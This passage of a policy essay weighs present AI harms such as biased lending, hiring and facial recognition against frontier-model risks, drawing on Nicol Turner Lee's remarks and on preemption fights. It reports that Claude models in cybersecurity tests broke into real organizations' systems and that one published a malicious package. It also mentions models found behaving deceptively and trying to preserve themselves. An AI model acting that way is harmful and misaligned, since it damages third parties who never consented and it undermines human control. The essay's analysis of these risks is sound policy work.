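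An attack on a power grid could easily do that much damage. It would be harder for the government to determine whether the danger was imminent while the model remained in-house. Much would depend on the independent evaluators, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. They would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a license, and the laboratories could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

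Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard," though not one so high that officials can never use the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted this reply and rejected it. He wrote that the government should be able to block a model first and argue about it afterward, because a frontier accident may be irreversible.

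Anthropic's draft bill was more cautious on civil rights. It would have overridden some state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but it expressly spared civil rights and child safety laws, including those that matter most to Turner Lee. But safety advocates preferred the stronger FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the proposal that the ACLU had attacked. A state rule requiring independent bias audits could still cause a dispute under Anthropic's draft, because it is both a civil rights law and a rule about third-party evaluation.

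Cimino said that the draft resolved ambiguities in the states' favor and preserved state common law on liability. But Anthropic conceded that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino wanted to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Those changes address the safety advocates' concerns, but the status of a bias audit would still depend on the general rule about ambiguities.

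### Colorado and the other states

Colorado's AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024, was the state law closest to Turner Lee's proposals. It covered developers and deployers of any system that is "a substantial factor in making" a consequential decision in areas such as housing, jobs or lending, according to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025). Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so it lacked the private right of action she proposes.

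On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block Colorado's act. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement three days after that, as Jung (2026) recounted in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. These events moved too quickly to show much about whether such a law would survive a full hearing. But state lawmakers moved to replace the act with a narrower one, and in late June Jung expected Governor Jared Polis to sign it.

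Other states had already chosen narrower laws or none. Utah focused on disclosure, a Texas sponsor narrowed a broad bill to cover government agencies, and Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on algorithmic discrimination. New York City requires audits of AI hiring tools and notice to applicants. A job applicant's protection therefore depends heavily on where she lives. ITIF makes a similar complaint about the 50 state data breach laws, which it says protect consumers unevenly and waste companies' time. A strong federal minimum would remove much of the unevenness, as would a weak federal maximum, but the maximum would do so by lowering everyone's protection.

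Civil rights groups defend state law partly because they doubt that federal agencies will act. The Leadership Conference's collection includes Damon Hewitt's essay "Why State Law is Critical to Holding Tech Companies Accountable and Protecting Civil Rights." State officials can also use laws that don't mention AI. New Jersey's attorney general has advised that the state's discrimination law covers automated tools, and the Obernolte-Trahan draft would have left general laws like that one in place.

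President Trump has put pressure on both kinds of state regulation. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. That puts two of Turner Lee's causes in conflict, because she also spent years studying unequal internet access. An earlier leaked draft, published in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, attributed both California's frontier disclosure law and Colorado's act to "fear-based regulatory capture." Tennessee legislators gutted a frontier-model bill after the White House intervened, and a Missouri bill on AI liability raised concern about losing $900 million in broadband funds, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*.

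The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). In March 2026 the White House also asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens" (Just Security, *Beware the AI Preemption Trap*). The Associated Press found that states were increasingly passing AI laws anyway (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, 2026). In early December, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate were still debating whether Congress should override those laws, Keith reported (*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

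## Whether present harms or frontier risks should come first

The disclosures and lawsuits that Turner Lee proposes would do more to help a rejected mortgage applicant than to restrain a dangerous model. She has rarely spoken directly about frontier risk, but her clearest remark suggests that she does not think it is exaggerated.

### Her remarks on frontier models

That remark comes from Brookings' *Understanding Pope Leo’s AI encyclical* (2026), a June podcast episode about the pope's letter on AI. Shortly before the recording, the White House had released an executive order that asked for a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Turner Lee said her first reaction to testing "very dangerous AI models" was "yes, we should," because nobody wants technology that can become a weapon against other countries or a country's own people. But she worried that if only the government oversaw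 these tools, it could use them for more surveillance and to identify people it does not consider "part of the fabric of our society."

So Turner Lee accepts that some models are dangerous enough to test before release, but objects to giving the government sole control. She didn't say who else should take part. She objected to leaving "the preservation of humanity" to a handful of companies, so she presumably wouldn't leave the testing to the developers either. Elham Tabassi, a Brookings colleague, pointed out that a voluntary framework gave the government no power to stop a release. Turner Lee agreed but didn't say whether the government should have that power.

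Summarizing the pope's concerns, Turner Lee also said in the episode that AI could "just destroy the world in which we know it." She went on to explain the destruction as division between people and their subjection to technology, though out of context the line sounds like a warning of extinction.

Her earlier remarks address the question less directly. In spring 2023 she contributed to Brookings' *Around the halls*, a set of short proposals for regulating generative AI. She recommended consumer disclosures as something Congress could achieve quickly. She listed dangers including bias, effects on work and the manipulation of democratic processes by "bad actors," but did not list extinction.

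That October she welcomed President Biden's executive order. Before interviewing her, PBS News reported in *Biden signs order establishing standards to manage artificial intelligence risks* that the order required tests to make sure AI could not help produce biological or nuclear weapons, and that it also addressed algorithmic discrimination. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI executive order deliver on its promises?*, she called it the country's "most aggressive proposal to advance equity, privacy, and national security" in AI. In March 2024 she defended the order before a House subcommittee as the minority's witness at a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI." Brookings published her testimony as Turner Lee (2024), *How the White House executive order on AI ensures an effective governance regime*. Support for a long order is weak evidence of what she thinks about each part of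 it, but she probably would not have defended this one if she considered weapons testing a waste of time.

In Brookings' *Tech outlooks for 2026* (2026), Turner Lee and her co-host Darrell West discussed state preemption, data centers, deepfakes, facial recognition and children's privacy, but not catastrophic risk. She came closest when she discussed Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to undress women in photographs. She had heard that the Defense Department was adopting it, and said she had "nightmares" about how the military might use it. Her examples were shaming and surveillance, including of women and transgender people in the military. She also complained that agencies were buying commercial tools without assessing their security.

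The podcast discussed extinction in a September 2026 episode, Brookings' *Weighing the existential risks of AI and the proposals to prevent them*, which West hosted with two guests and without Turner Lee. Her absence is weak evidence of her views on the topic, since she and West often record separately.

In these remarks, Turner Lee does not reject catastrophic risk, estimate its probability or say that it matters less than discrimination. Her choice of subjects suggests a priority, but it may also reflect her expertise as a sociologist who studies unequal access. Her remarks support only the conclusion that she wants dangerous models tested and spends most of her own effort on other problems.

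### How good is the evidence for each?

People who want present harms to come first often combine three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that there is better evidence for these harms, that they are more urgent, and that attention to frontier risk takes attention away from them.

The first claim is the easiest to defend. Obermeyer and colleagues could check a hospital algorithm against patients' records, and Bommasani and colleagues could check hiring software against real applications, but nobody can do the same for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. In an analysis for legislators, California Assembly staff contrasted the "concrete, common risks" of automated decision systems with frontier risks that were "for the moment, speculative and remote" but might prove catastrophic or even existential. They also noted that researchers had found models behaving deceptively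 and trying to preserve themselves, and that advanced AI could help people make biological and chemical weapons. Whether these behaviors and capabilities would ever lead to a disaster remained speculative.

A risk can be large even when there is little evidence for it. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected loss would be 8 million lives. At one in a million, it would be 8,000. Nobody has measured the probability, so to judge it people have to look at whether models already do some of the things that a catastrophe would require.

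The evidence on this question changed in 2026. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models got into outside organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the setup connected to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, put a malicious package into a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly because they discounted signs that the systems were real and continued their tasks. It found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

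The strongest objection to calling frontier risk speculative is that models from three developers have already broken into real organizations that nobody meant them to attack. Such a break-in is still far from a catastrophe. People left the connection open by mistake, and developers can isolate their tests better. But isolation would not change the models' readiness to ignore evidence that they were doing real damage, and that readiness would matter more in a model with greater abilities or wider access.

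The incidents also make present harm and future risk harder to separate. The organizations whose systems the models entered had not agreed to take part in a test, much as a job applicant may not know that software is scoring her. Unlike the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe, they can seek compensation if they suffered a loss, so Turner Lee's remedy of a lawsuit would be of some use to them, even though she designed it for people who lose a loan or a job.

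Her side can reply, with good reason, that none of this gives redress to anyone whom an algorithm has treated unfairly. Porcha Woodruff lost her lawsuit over her arrest in Detroit. Colorado's broad law against algorithmic discrimination faced a court order before it could do much. Many applicants whom hiring software repeatedly rejected have probably never learned why. Stronger evidence of frontier risk adds a second problem without reducing the first. That is a reason to keep civil rights on the agenda, but it doesn't settle which problem a legislator with time for only one bill should choose.

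### Urgency and the September 2026 warnings

Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) the day after the Center for AI Safety released its statement on extinction. They argued that other AI risks "are as important, and are much more urgent." They thought a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever people fear from a rogue AI, and much sooner.

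This is a good reason to worry about misuse before loss of control, but a weaker reason to put discrimination before frontier risk, because misuse that requires a highly capable model is itself a frontier risk. Someone who uses such a model to attack a power grid is a rogue human in their sense.

In the 2023 collection to which Turner Lee also contributed, Mark MacCarthy, a nonresident fellow at her center, wanted "not a dime of public money" spent on what he called science fiction fantasies of AI gaining independent power over humans. He said the first priority was funding agencies to enforce existing law. In Brookings' 2025 *Are AI existential risks real*, he still wanted policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks, but he now thought it "crucial" that policymakers understand the existential threat. Turner Lee has not published a similar ranking, and his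 view shouldn't be taken as hers.

Urgency depends on what happens if people wait. Waiting to address present harms means more people lose loans, jobs or medical care, and some of those losses compound, as they do for people with thin credit files. In the February 2026 podcast, West argued that a few years without state regulation would leave AI so embedded in daily life that it would be almost impossible to regulate. Turner Lee agreed, and later said that the government's use of facial recognition in deportations could set a precedent that the country "may not be able to return from."

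Advocates of frontier regulation also argue that some harms can't be undone, though they have a more extreme outcome in mind. They consider a danger some years away already urgent if preparing for it would take just as long. Congress has discussed frontier rules since 2023 without passing a general law, so a danger arriving in 2030 would leave less time to prepare than it seems.

In September 2026 several people inside the industry said the time was much shorter. Franzen (2026) recounted their statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and said both companies were "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Days later Dario Amodei,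 Anthropic's chief executive, called for laboratories and governments to cooperate in pacing frontier development and to let in more outside observers. He said AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

If Amodei is even roughly right, MacCarthy's advice about where to focus most of the effort is out of date. But these are forecasts. Hubinger's figure is one expert's judgment, not based on a count of past cases, and Amodei runs a company that sells the technology and would be subject to any rules. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, described growing alarm inside the industry and a struggle to turn the warnings into action. PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) explained that the warnings also revived the older argument about whether advanced AI could escape human control.

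Franzen was unmoved by talk of extinction and worried more that some people would use AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans." This is close to the fear of surveillance that Turner Lee had voiced in June, and it is a serious objection to the view that a model is safe if humans control it. It is a less convincing reason to leave frontier models alone, because a more capable model would also help people oppress others.

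A slowdown would do little by itself about the harms Turner Lee has documented. The hospital algorithm, the credit scores and Detroit's facial recognition software were in use before the current frontier models existed, and they would stay in use during any pause in training. A slowdown could give agencies time to write rules before vendors build newer models into hiring and lending tools, but only if the agencies used the time that way. Amodei's request for outside observers partly addresses her objection to oversight by the government alone, though she would probably ask who the observers were. On the June podcast, she complained that safety, security and consumer protection problems remain unsolved because "the right people aren't sitting at the table."

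### Does frontier risk crowd out civil rights?

Researchers have directly tested only the third claim, about distraction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. They published the results in PNAS as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Some participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then compared how much each group worried about different risks.

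The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more than existential risk did. This suggests that public worry is not a fixed quantity, since more of one fear did not mean less of the other.

Survey data from Pew fit this result. In Turner Lee and Anderson (2025), *What experts and the public think about AI*, Monica Anderson of the Pew Research Center said that more than half of the American public and more than half of AI experts were concerned about bias in AI. That was two years after the extinction statement. A single survey can't show whether concern about bias would otherwise have been higher, so the experiments are better evidence.

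But survey respondents can say they are very concerned about every risk on a list, whereas a Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both a laboratory for testing frontier models and civil rights lawyers. Reading a few headlines is also very different from being lobbied for years. Hoes and Gilardi's results are therefore evidence against the claim that talk of extinction makes the public forget about discrimination, but they don't show how such talk affects legislators' time or funders' budgets.

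Recent history gives a rough test of the political version. MacCarthy observed that policymakers had turned away from existential risk by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. If attention to that risk had been crowding out civil rights, civil rights should have gained when it faded. The opposite happened in the United States, where President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, ending both the reporting rules for frontier developers and the instructions to agencies on discrimination. This is one episode with an obvious cause, a change of president, so it can't settle the matter. But it suggests that general opposition to AI regulation has set civil rights advocates back more than competition from people worried about extinction has.

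The way Congress bargains gives the distraction claim better support. The Obernolte-Trahan draft, for example, put state antidiscrimination rules at risk in exchange for federal duties on frontier developers. Negotiators can make such a trade without forgetting about civil rights, if they value them less than what they get in return.

Some critics think that framing AI risk around hypothetical powerful minds is itself harmful. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made this argument with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell in a joint reply to the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. They wrote that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations," and that talk of such minds draws attention from the companies responsible. Turner Lee's "People discriminate, not computers" makes much the same point about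 responsibility. She has also complained that a handful of companies are designing the world they want to live in. But Gebru and her colleagues rejected the letter's account of the danger, whereas Turner Lee supported testing for it three years later, when much stronger models were in use.

Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, who had volunteered on the 2023 extinction statement, responded in TIME to the critics. They wrote that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for industry. They called the choice between present harms and emerging risks a "false dichotomy" that makes it harder to deal with the causes they share. The hospital algorithm and the 2026 break-ins are a possible example. The algorithm predicted cost rather than illness, and the models kept pursuing a test objective past the point where the testers would have wanted them to stop. Both systems did well at their assigned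 task but badly at what people wanted. The fixes have little in common, though, because the hospital's vendor needed a better target for its predictions, while Anthropic needed secure test environments and models that respond appropriately to evidence of real harm.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, argued for addressing both present harms and frontier risks, an approach he called "yes/and." He said it would be reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Anderljung and Korinek proposed what frontier regulation could include: safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are building, and ways to enforce compliance. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* adds a tactical argument for an alliance, that divided supporters of regulation are easier to defeat. The revocation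 of Biden's order gives that warning some support.

Turner Lee's June remarks place her closer to Hendrycks than to Gebru on whether to test dangerous models. They also raise a problem that "yes/and" doesn't address, which is that an office given early access to the most capable models for testing also gains a powerful tool. Congress could bar the office from sharing that access with police or immigration authorities and let outside auditors check that it complied. Turner Lee hasn't proposed this, but it would let the government test for weapons risks without gaining the means of surveillance she fears.
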